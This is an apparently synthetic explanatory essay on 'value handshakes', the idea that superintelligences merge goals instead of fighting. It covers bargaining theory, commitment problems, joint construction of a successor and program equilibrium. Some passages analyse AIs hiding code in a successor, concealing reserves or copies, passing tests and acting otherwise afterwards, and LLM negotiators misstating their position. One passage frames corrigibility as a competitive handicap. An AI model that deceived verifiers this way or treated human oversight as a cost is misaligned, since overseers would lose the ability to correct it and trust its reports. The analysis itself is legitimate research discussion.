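# Value handshakes: would superintelligent civilizations that meet merge their goals instead of fighting?

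## What is a value handshake, and where does the idea come from?

A value handshake is a proposed way for two superintelligences with different goals to settle their rivalry without a war. They agree on a compromise goal, build a single successor that pursues it, hand over everything they own to it, and stop existing as separate agents. A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, engineering and strategy. Nobody has observed such a deal. The case for it rests on game theory, social choice theory (how to combine the preferences of several parties into one) and philosophy about what it means for a goal to survive.

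The term "value handshake" comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Alexander imagines that humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs expand and meet somewhere in the middle. Silly goals like these are a convention in this field. Paperclips and thumbtacks are easy to count, and the two goals have nothing in common, so the argument can't rely on shared sympathy.

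Alexander lists several reasons for the two AIs not to fight. Either might lose and be destroyed permanently. Both would have to divert resources from making paperclips or thumbtacks to making weapons. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it. The loser might destroy whatever it could not keep, in the worst case by triggering vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy and destroys everything in its path. Finally, both AIs might be good enough at prediction to know how the war would end, which would leave little reason to fight it.

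Suppose both sides put the paperclip AI's chance of victory at 60 percent and the thumbtack AI's at 40. They could sign a peace treaty and split the universe. Alexander thinks that superintelligences that trusted each other could do better by both overwriting their own programming with that of a "child superintelligence", agreed in advance, which makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. In his view, this improves on the treaty because each material can go to the product it suits better without any trading, and because a third party that threatened the pair would face a single opponent.

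His point about prediction is hard to reconcile with those odds. If both AIs could foresee the outcome, the paperclip AI's chance of winning would be 1 or 0, and the losing side would have much less to bargain with. A 60-40 merger requires both AIs to assign the same odds to a war that neither can predict, because its outcome depends on chance or on more detail than either can compute.

### The basic terms, with numbers

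If the paperclip maximizer (A) and the thumbtack maximizer (B) met and fought over 100 units of resources, the war would destroy 20 units and the winner would take the other 80. A would win with probability 0.6.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest one for A counts the units that end up as paperclips, and the simplest one for B counts the units that end up as thumbtacks. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. A "maximizer" always picks the action with the highest expected utility. A's expected utility from war is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48, and B's is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 0 = 32. These sum to 80 because the war destroys the rest of the units.

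In this calculation, the danger of being wiped out gives A no extra reason to avoid war. An agent that cares only about the expected number of paperclips is indifferent between a 60 percent chance of 80 units and a guaranteed 48, so the 48 already includes the danger. War is a bad choice because it wastes resources. The calculation leaves out two of Alexander's worries, that the winner might be left weakened and that the loser might resort to scorched-earth tactics. Both would make war worth even less to at least one side.

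The disagreement point is what each party expects to get without a deal, here 48 units for A and 32 for B. Both parties prefer any division of the intact 100 units that gives each of them more than that to fighting. Economists call the set of such divisions the bargaining range, which here includes a 60 to 40 split.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. War is not Pareto optimal, because the 20 lost units could have gone to either side. The 60-40 split is, and so is a split of 100 to nothing, because Pareto optimality requires only that nothing is wasted, not that the split is fair. The Pareto optimal outcomes form the Pareto frontier. On a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, the frontier in this example is a straight line from 100 units for A to 100 units for B.

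A merger replaces A and B with one successor that receives all their resources. In the usual proposal, the successor's utility function is a weighted sum, meaning A's utility function times one weight plus B's times another. A party's weight is different from its share, which is the fraction of the resources that ends up serving its goal. Alexander's 60-40 mix describes shares, and giving the successor weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would not necessarily produce it.

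If A and B had no other rivals, their successor would be a singleton, meaning a single agent or order with decisive control over its whole region.

Real AIs may not have anything as tidy as a utility function. If an AI learned its behaviour through training, its goals may be encoded in a neural network, with no explicit formula. Two such AIs could still negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise, but they could not write that compromise down as a simple sum of two utility functions and check it.

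### From a mailing list to a name

The idea is about ten years older than its name. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had earlier designed b-money, a form of digital money cited in the bitcoin white paper, posted it in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and the far future. The message, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts, and opportunities missed because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds the permanent cost of getting managers and staff to work for the owners' benefit instead of their own.

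Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice but can merge without the permanent expense. They create a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Unlike employees, who keep their own interests, the new AI would have only the goal its makers gave it. The original AIs have to verify that goal once, during construction. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running.

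Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might achieve nearly the same result if every member of a group adopted the same utility function and a trusted third party verified that they had. That process could stall when only two groups remain, because there would be no third party left to verify the change.

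In Dai's message, the AIs merge to reduce the effort and resources that cooperation takes, and war plays no part. Dai leaves open where the weights come from. Alexander's story adds the threat of war in the background and suggests that the weights could come from each side's odds of winning.

Dai had been working that same week on the problem of trust, which arises because an AI can show its counterpart one program and run another. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, a thread titled "prove your source code" appeared two days before *trade or merge?*. Tim Freeman, who also wrote on SL4, suggested that the AI have a replacement built while both sides watch, so that the other side sees which program goes into it. The AI then shuts down and passes its resources to the replacement. In a merger, one jointly built successor replaces both parties. The method is called joint construction.

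By September Dai had doubts about the idea. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, describes an AI that gets 1 point of utility if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise, and another AI that wants the same for staples. They cannot both succeed. A successor that added the two utility functions together would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, however small the difference, and drop the other. If the AI whose goal had the slightly worse chance could foresee this, it would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that gave each goal close to a 50 percent chance, but an agent that follows standard decision theory never prefers a coin flip between two goals to the better of the two. So two AIs that follow standard decision theory may be able to merge only if their successor does not follow it.

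Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Trying a combination reduces utility by 2, and getting the contents adds 3. Each AI on its own would try its guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the contents, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35, and leave the safe shut. Knowing this, the two AIs would choose not to merge. Dai had therefore found problems with the simple weighted sum within two months of first proposing it.

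In 2009 the discussion moved to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, where people were working out how AIs might cooperate if they could read each other's source code. In a post on 31 July, "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", Dai suggested assuming instead that AIs could securely merge into a joint machine that would make their later decisions.

Alexander's essay followed on 1 April 2018, which was both April Fools' Day and during Passover, and he used the coincidence as an excuse to speculate about God. His term was "values handshakes", and the handshake between galaxies is only one part of a much larger argument. Another part is acausal trade, in which parties that never communicate strike a bargain by each using a model of the other to work out what it would agree to. Alexander supposes that superintelligences in separate universes could bargain this way, and that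 all of them would do best to join a pact and replace their own values with an average. The result would be one vast entity whose goal is the moral law. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. The meeting between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs doesn't require any of it, because those two can talk to each other.

A year later, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) considered it likely that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees need the inhabitants to respect property, and Hanson hoped that robots would do so if they kept the peace among themselves with the same laws. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves,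 so preserving today's legal institutions for their use would probably be futile.

The other implication concerns AI safety. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that a human can shut them down or change how they work. Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that is not corrigible or that answers to different people. If the ability to merge is a large part of what makes an AI competitive, then making AIs corrigible puts them at a disadvantage that few people had considered. In this version, the AIs that merge are on Earth.

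### Why distant civilizations might meet

Alexander's version needs two civilizations that start far apart and run into each other. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models such meetings between "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold, and last until another such civilization displaces them. If life has to pass several very improbable "hard steps" to reach the human level, most advanced life should appear long after today, and humanity looks strangely early. Grabby civilizations would explain this, because a species can find itself in empty space only if it arises before they fill it. We see no such civilizations, which suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light and so arrive soon after their light does. On these assumptions, they already hold 40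 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The earliest civilizations tend to end up with the most space, so the parties to a meeting may well be unequal. The paper makes no assumption about whether they fight or live peacefully side by side when they meet.

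Those dates are uncertain. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose a history of life on Earth without hard steps, which would remove much of the puzzle the model is meant to solve. The astronomer David Kipping had objected to the same assumption. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, stressing that each of the model's three parameters comes from an observation: the empty sky, humanity's early date, and the billion years or so that remain for life on Earth. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, has since built a simpler model without hard steps. In it, expansion at only a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, would have filled half the universe by now if it had begun more often than about once per million galaxies. Kipping takes this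 as a tight limit on how common such behaviour can be. If expanding civilizations are rare enough, the expansion of space could keep some of them apart forever. Otherwise, those that start in different places and do not stop will eventually share a border.

Suppose A and B do share one. The proposal then makes three claims, each of which could be false even if the ones before it are true. The first is that A and B would make a deal at all, with 48 and 32 units as the alternative. The second is that the deal would be a merger rather than an ordinary treaty. The third is that their values would survive the merger. Even if a successor kept the agreement exactly and turned 60 units into paperclips, it would still be an open question whether A's goal had survived in it or ended when A shut down.

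## Why would two superintelligences prefer a deal to a war?

War is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B, so the bargaining range covers every division that gives A between 48 and 68 of the 100 units. The range is 20 units wide, which is the amount the war would waste.

The argument that a costly war leaves room for a bargain comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tries to explain why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in, and avoid the cost of fighting. In his model, two states dispute a territory of size 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the territory. War is then worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any division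 that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war. In the paperclip example, p is 0.6, A's expected cost is 0.12 and B's is 0.08, which gives the same range of 0.48 to 0.68.

If this is right, some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. A state may expect to gain more than it loses from a war, but it could gain even more from a bargain. The lack of a world government leaves states free to attack each other, but it doesn't explain why they would choose war over a bargain. Fearon asks what keeps two rational sides from finding or accepting a bargain in the range.

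His result rests on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither side enjoys gambling, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over as finely as they like.

The range of divisions both AIs would accept depends on their attitudes to risk. If A's utility were the square root of its number of units, so that each extra unit mattered less than the one before, A would accept a guaranteed 29 units in place of a 60 percent chance of 80. If both AIs' utilities were the squares of their units instead, so that each extra unit mattered more, A would demand at least 62 units and B at least 51, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. They could still avoid war by holding a lottery for all 100 units, with a 60 percent chance of A winning. Both would prefer this to war however much they liked risk, because the odds are the same and the prize is 100 units instead of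 80.

A lottery also helps when the disputed good can't be divided. Fearon accepts that indivisible goods could in principle cause a rational war, but he finds this less convincing than his other explanations. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere, and the sides can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when a good is indivisible, there are still deals that both sides would prefer to war. But the loser of a lottery may not accept the result. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which is about artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities at least as broad as a human's), gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the loser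 has no reason to give up the site without a fight unless something binds it to the result. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

### When only one side knows its strength

The other main cause of rational war in Fearon's account is private information, something one side knows about its ability or willingness to fight that the other doesn't. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would expect 80 units from war, and no division of the 100 units gives both sides 80.

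Rational agents with the same information should reach the same odds, though, so a disagreement like this shows that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Fearon allows that military analysts with identical information can disagree because the world is too complicated for them, but he counts that as a limit on their rationality. Superintelligences would be less limited, but each would also have a far more complicated opponent to predict. Whichever the cause of the disagreement, both sides could gain by sharing what they know and agreeing on one estimate, and the hard part is explaining why they don't.

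Suppose A is either strong, and would win with probability 0.8, or weak, and would win with probability 0.4. Only A knows which. War is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 units to a strong A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to a weak one. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights. To keep the numbers round, assume that A accepts an offer that exactly equals what it expects from war. B has two offers worth considering:

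| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 64 units | A accepts, B keeps 36 | A accepts, B keeps 36 |
| 32 units | A fights, B expects 16 | A accepts, B keeps 68 |

Let q be B's estimate of the probability that A is strong. The high offer gives B 36 units for certain. The low offer gives B an average of 68(1 − q) + 16q, or 68 − 52q. The low offer is better for B when q is below 32/52, or about 0.62.

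At even odds, B's overall estimate of A's chance of winning is 0.6, as in the original example. The low offer then gives B 42 units on average, so B makes it. Half the time A turns out to be strong and war follows, with an average loss of 10 units. Neither side has made a mistake, and B, who knew the offer might start a war, would make it again.

A can't solve this by telling B that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same. If B believed the claim, a weak A would get 64 units instead of 32. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side generally makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. A strong state can try to prove its strength by doing something a weak one wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilizing its army. But such signals often work because they create a real danger of war.

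Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese based their estimate on much better intelligence and a plan of attack built around it. To convince the Russians, Japan would have had to explain what it knew, and the Russians could have used that to prepare.

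Current AI systems show a faint version of the same incentive. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models acted as buyers in simulated supply-chain negotiations. Buyers with more to gain from a deal disclosed this truthfully 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for those with less to gain. Some described terms as barely acceptable while their private reasoning showed a large profit. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but it is only about four percentage points, and these models are far simpler than A and B.

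### Could superintelligences reveal their strength safely?

In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources accordingly. Another replied with Fearon's argument that an agent with something to gain from secrecy won't share what it knows.

Proof is more useful to A than talk, but A needs a reason to provide it. Economists have an argument, known as unraveling, that the possibility of proof can lead all agents to reveal their strength. The strongest prove their strength to get better terms, their rivals conclude that anyone who stays silent is weaker, the next strongest then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on down. In the example, this fails at the first step because if A proved that it was strong, B would offer 64 units, which is no more than A expects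 from war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses this kind of situation, in which the party that receives the information uses it to offer the other only the least it would accept. Complete concealment can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone.

The optimist in the LessWrong discussion answered that B could bind itself in advance to reward proven strength. If B promised 70 units to an A that proved it was strong, a strong A would gain 6 units by coming forward, and B would keep 30 units instead of the 16 it would expect from a war. B could offer 32 units to an A that stayed silent. If A were equally likely to be strong or weak, B's average would rise from 42 to 49, so B would want to make the promise.

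The objection was that disclosure can destroy the advantage. Suppose A is strong because of a secret weapon that B could counter once it understood how the weapon worked. Proving its strength would cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.4, and the value of war to A from 64 units to 32. A would have to be sure of B's promise before saying anything. Even mentioning that a secret exists would give B a reason to look for it, and the secret might be a way of cheating on promises. B might also have to reveal its source code to show that its promise was real, which would expose its own secrets. One participant concluded that both sides would have to hand everything to a neutral arbiter with control over all the relevant resources. Setting up such an arbiter comes close to building the merged superintelligence before the bargaining has begun.

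Another proposal was to replace the large war with a small one. A and B would fight over 1 percent of the universe, or simulate the war, and treat the result as binding. If they fought over 1 of the 100 units and destroyed a fifth of it, the winner would take 99.8 units, compared with 80 after a full war. As long as the odds were the same in both wars, B and both types of A would expect more from the small one. Neither side would have to prove anything beforehand. The method would even suit AIs that had shared all their information and still disagreed about the odds, since each would be willing to bet on its own estimate.

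B might still refuse, because at even odds it expects 39.9 units from the small war and 42 from making the low offer and risking the large one. Setting aside five units for B before the contest would be enough to change that. Making the small war a fair test of the large one is harder. A weapon that depends on surprise may work only once, so A would have to use it up or fight without it. A simulation needs accurate data from both sides, which brings back the incentive to lie. The loser would also have to accept the result with most of its forces intact. The optimist conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that almost nothing is known about it, but still expected them to find some way to avoid the waste.

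DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, work out what kind of promise would be enough. In their example, country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 could launch a surprise attack, but it would lose more by striking the wrong place than it would gain by striking the right one, so at even odds it doesn't try. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore turns them away, and if country 1 initially thought a strong army unlikely enough, the two go to war.

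DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each side commits, in a form the other can examine, to reveal its private information and then carry out the agreed division only if its opponent has made the matching commitment. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the opponent. Country 2 can now admit the inspectors, because it does so only after country 1 has bound itself not to strike the weak point. A side that tried to cheat would face punishment from an opponent whose secrets it had not learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each side gets at least what it could secure under punishment. This includes every efficient outcome, and therefore every bargain in the range.

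If the commitments are computer programs, each program has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the first will do, so the predictions could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this by giving the programs a small probability, ε, of cooperating unconditionally at each step. A player can then gain a little by cheating, but at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

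Reading an AI's program could also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that the AIs put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other completely but report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

Such a deal requires each AI to show that the program it displays is the one that really governs its behaviour, and AIs with separate origins may not be able to read each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar objection, that revealing source code may be impractical and the two sides may have incompatible ways of making commitments. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), many results on credible commitment and mutual transparency are still theoretical. Civilizations from different galaxies would start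 with no shared hardware or programming language, though they would probably have much more time and skill to deal with this than anyone has today.

Clifton suggests that a large civilization's willingness to fight may depend on too many factors to summarize, a problem that more skill might not solve. A rival could learn how willing it is only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do, and might be unable to verify that the information it received was real. B could then never classify A as simply "strong" or "weak", and would still run some risk of mistakenly offering too little.

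Transparency also makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that in games where players choose programs that can read each other to some degree, any pair of fixed actions that was an equilibrium in the original game is still one, however much the programs can see. If both AIs were set to attack regardless, and neither would gain by holding back alone, reading each other's code would give neither a reason to change.

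DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops the assumption that AIs reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni leaves out private information to simplify the model, although he expects it to exist. Bargaining can still fail in the model if the two sides commit to incompatible demands before either knows the other's commitment.

### When no bargaining range exists

Unlike in the cases so far, there would be no bargain to find if B were replaced by an AI whose only goal is to have as few paperclips as possible. War would put an expected 48 units into paperclips. A would accept only a deal that produced more than that, and its opponent only a deal that produced less. The 20 units that war destroys are no loss to the opponent, since they will never become paperclips. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, including war. Game theorists call such situations constant-sum because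 the two utilities add up to the same total whatever happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict as an outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, so a war between these two would not count as conflict under that definition.

A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer compete for every atom, but their goals are not exactly opposed, because both lose when an atom goes to neither of them. Two goals are exactly opposed only if one is the reverse of the other, which would be a strange coincidence between civilizations that developed independently.

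Milder hostility narrows the range of possible deals but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose A and B each subtract half a point for every unit the other gets. A would then need at least 54.7 units to prefer peace, B would let A have at most 61.3, and the range would shrink from 20 units to 6.7. If they each subtracted a full point, their goals would be exactly opposed and the range would vanish. If only A subtracted a full point, A would need 58 units and a deal would still be possible. But A might also value destroying B, apart from any dislike of thumbtacks. If victory meant B's destruction and A valued that as much as 34 extra units, war would be worth 48 + 0.6 × 34 = 68.4 to A, slightly more than the 68 units B would give up. A merger might solve this, because B would stop existing as a separate agent, but only if A counted that as destruction.

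Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI would lose nothing by going to war, but treats that case as one end of a spectrum that also includes unforgiving AIs, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. Competition can produce such preferences. If a training process keeps the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by harming the others, even if this lowers its own score somewhat. An AI trained this way might remain hostile in a negotiation where hostility no longer serves any purpose. Its hostility would narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. This would make every other obstacle to a deal worse, because a smaller misjudgment of the rival's strength could put an offer outside that range.

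A civilization can also go to war against its own interest if the part that decides doesn't suffer the losses. Fearon considers this very important in real wars, where leaders may enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but he sets it aside to study states that act as one. A superintelligence that spans many galaxies might not act as one either, because its parts may need millions of years to exchange a message. Suppose a faction within A controls the weapons, and would keep 10 units if A won, lose nothing if A lost, and get 5 units in peacetime. With a 0.6 chance of victory, the faction expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 units from war, so it would choose war even though A as a whole would be worse off. The rest of A could give the faction another unit or two out of the 20 that peace would save, but the faction would have to believe that these transfers would continue after it gave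 up the weapons.

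## Could each side be sure that the other keeps the deal?

A and B might know everything about each other's strength and still fight, because neither will accept a deal that it expects the other to break. The discussion of Dai's 2019 post on coordination contains a simple example of this commitment problem. Suppose two countries both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead and letting A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nothing enforces the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll. This raises A's overall chance of taking over B to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B will refuse to roll if it cares more about its independence than about money. B could instead surrender at once in return for compensation for giving up its one-in-ten chance of staying independent,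 but A could take the compensation back once it ruled B.

The lottery for all 100 units, meant to spare the paperclip and thumbtack maximizers a war, can fail in the same way. If A attacked whenever it lost, B would have to win both the lottery and the war to get any units, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. B would then expect 0.16 × 80 = 12.8 units, compared with 32 from fighting at the start.

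A plain division is more stable. If A held 60 units and B held 40, and their odds in a war stayed the same, neither would want to attack, because A would expect only 48 units from war and B only 32. The same is true of any division inside the bargaining range, as long as the balance of strength doesn't change. If A's chance of winning later rose to 0.8, war would be worth 64 units to A, and it would attack. A merger changes the balance of strength about as much as possible, because each side gives up everything it has. If B handed over its resources first, A would have no reason to hand over its own.

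### Building the successor together

Joint construction is meant to solve this. In a version from a 2017 LessWrong discussion about war between rational agents, the AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it at a site both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down, leaving it to pursue the combined goal. The participant who described this thought neither AI would have to prove its rationality, because they could arrange the process so that any deviation would help the other side. A sceptic replied that almost every business deal they had seen involved some cheating, in a new form each time. The response was that superintelligences could devise a far more secure process than people can. That is plausible, but any cheater would also be a superintelligence.

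The method deals well with false source code, because A's present program matters much less if A is going to shut down. B mainly needs to know which program goes into the successor, and it can watch that program being installed.

A could still plant something in the design or the hardware that later restores A's goal alone. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a present-day proposal for checking computation between hostile states, sets the standard that a verifier should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter. In a merger, even a tiny evasion could matter, because a few hidden instructions might redirect all 100 units, so B has to rely on catching it. Suppose that a successful plant would give A 100 units, and that discovery would lead to war, which is worth 48 units to A. If B would catch the plant with probability d, A expects 100 − 52d units from cheating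 and 60 from honesty. Honesty is better for A only if d is above 40/52, or about 77 percent. B has to reach that probability for every trick A might think of, including those B has not thought of.

The transfer raises the question of who goes first, and Dai suggested an answer in the 2009 discussion of secure merging. The two AIs could program the successor to act as A would if only A hands over its resources, to act as B would if only B does, and to carry out the compromise only if both do. If A went first and B held back, B would face a successor that fought for paperclips just as A would have. B would expect 32 units from war and 40 from completing the merger, so it would hand over its resources too.

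This works only if the transfer itself doesn't weaken A too much. Suppose A's forces can't fight while they change hands, which raises B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. An attack would then be worth 48 units to B, more than its 40 units from the deal. If A moved its forces in ten batches, and each batch raised B's chance by only 0.02 while in transit, an attack would be worth 33.6 units and B would wait. Gradual transfer therefore helps, because each step makes an attack only slightly more valuable, and B's share of the 20 units that peace saves outweighs that increase.

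An original that refused to shut down would be dangerous mainly if it had also kept something back. One participant in the 2017 discussion objected that if the two originals were supposed to shut down at the same moment, either could cheat by staying on. But an honest original would have nothing left to fight with by then.

Hidden reserves are harder to rule out, because B can count what A hands over but not what A conceals. If A hid 10 units, the successor would divide the remaining 90. A would end up with 54 + 10 = 64 units and B with 36, which B would still prefer to war. B would do worse than in war only if A hid more than 20 units, since 40 percent of 80 is 32. B therefore needs good evidence that A has no large reserve, but not a perfect inventory. It could also insist on a successor that turned any reserve it later found into thumbtacks. A spare copy of A's own program would be much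 easier to hide than a fleet. One participant in the 2019 discussion argued that AIs might therefore find it harder than humans do to enforce agreements, since code can copy itself almost anywhere, while a person has a body and can't easily hide from a government.

If A and B are the only two powers left, no court or other outsider can enforce the deal. In the 2009 discussion, Dai sketched a small formal model of how such a deal could work. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program. The players can then transfer their resources to a machine and let it make their moves. If everyone sends the same program, and that program cooperates only when everyone has sent it and transferred their resources, nobody gains by doing anything else. But the model assumes that the service is honest. A and B would have to replace it with a building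 site that both watch, because neither would have any other reason to trust it.

Cryptography can replace an outsider for some purposes. With secure multi-party computation, three colleagues can find out which of them earns the most without revealing their salaries to each other or anyone else. A and B might use something similar to calculate the terms of a deal, but it wouldn't show either of them that a fleet had been handed over.

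### When programs can read each other

Game theorists have studied what two agents could achieve if each were a program that could read the other before acting. Their usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses these payoffs:

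| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

For A and B, cooperating could mean keeping the agreement, and defecting could mean attacking. If they choose only once and can't read each other, both defect and get 0.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs could escape this outcome. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both do, each gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would meet defection and get at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of choices a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* notes that these early constructions are brittle because they depend on an exact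 match. An extra space in one program's text would end the cooperation, even if it had no effect on how the program ran.

A more flexible program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It checks proofs up to a fixed maximum length and defects if it finds none. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a proof. If the other program always defects, no valid proof exists, so DupocBot defects too and gets 0 instead of −1.

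It is less obvious what two copies of DupocBot would do, since what each can prove depends on what the other can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, implies that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this conditional from the copies' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The copies therefore find the proof and cooperate, and each gets 2.

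The original theorem ignores the length of proofs, but a real program can't search forever. In 2016, Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI cooperation, proved a version for programs with limited resources. It implies that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if their search limit is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes a computer-checked proof of this. It also shows that DupocBot beats its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. DupocBot, which needs proof of cooperation before it cooperates, defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

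Demanding proof can also prevent mutual cooperation. Some programs cooperate only because their own search has failed, and DupocBot would have to prove that failure before cooperating with them. If the proof were too long for DupocBot to find, it would defect against a program that was about to cooperate.

These theorems assume that each player will run the code it shows, which is what joint construction has to establish. They also assume that both players accept the same rules of proof, and that short enough proofs about the programs exist. Arbitrary programs can be very hard to analyse. In a 2013 tournament, entrants could submit any program, and each program received its opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers ignored this code and played randomly.

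Suppose a planted mechanism lets each player swap its program for one that does whatever the player wants and that the opponent can't tell apart from the original. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that reading the code then makes no difference to which outcomes are stable when each player settles on one program, so in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual defection is stable. Testing the successor would not necessarily help, because if B knows only how it behaves in a set of tests, A could build it to behave well in all of them and do something else afterwards.

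Most real cases will fall somewhere between perfect transparency and none. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AIs, told the podcast AXRP that he expects the transparency of AIs to be "very fuzzy", like that of human organizations, whose rules let outsiders predict part of what they will do. The same *Formalization* paper simulates this middle ground with eight kinds of program that play the prisoner's dilemma with imperfect information about their opponents. It measures transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure that their partner was suitable, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 percent confidence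 needed a transparency of 0.14. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency, and an AI about to hand over everything it owns would presumably want to be close to certain. The exact thresholds depend on the library of programs and the kind of information, but the simulations show how a small loss of transparency could end cooperation altogether.

### Experiments with language models

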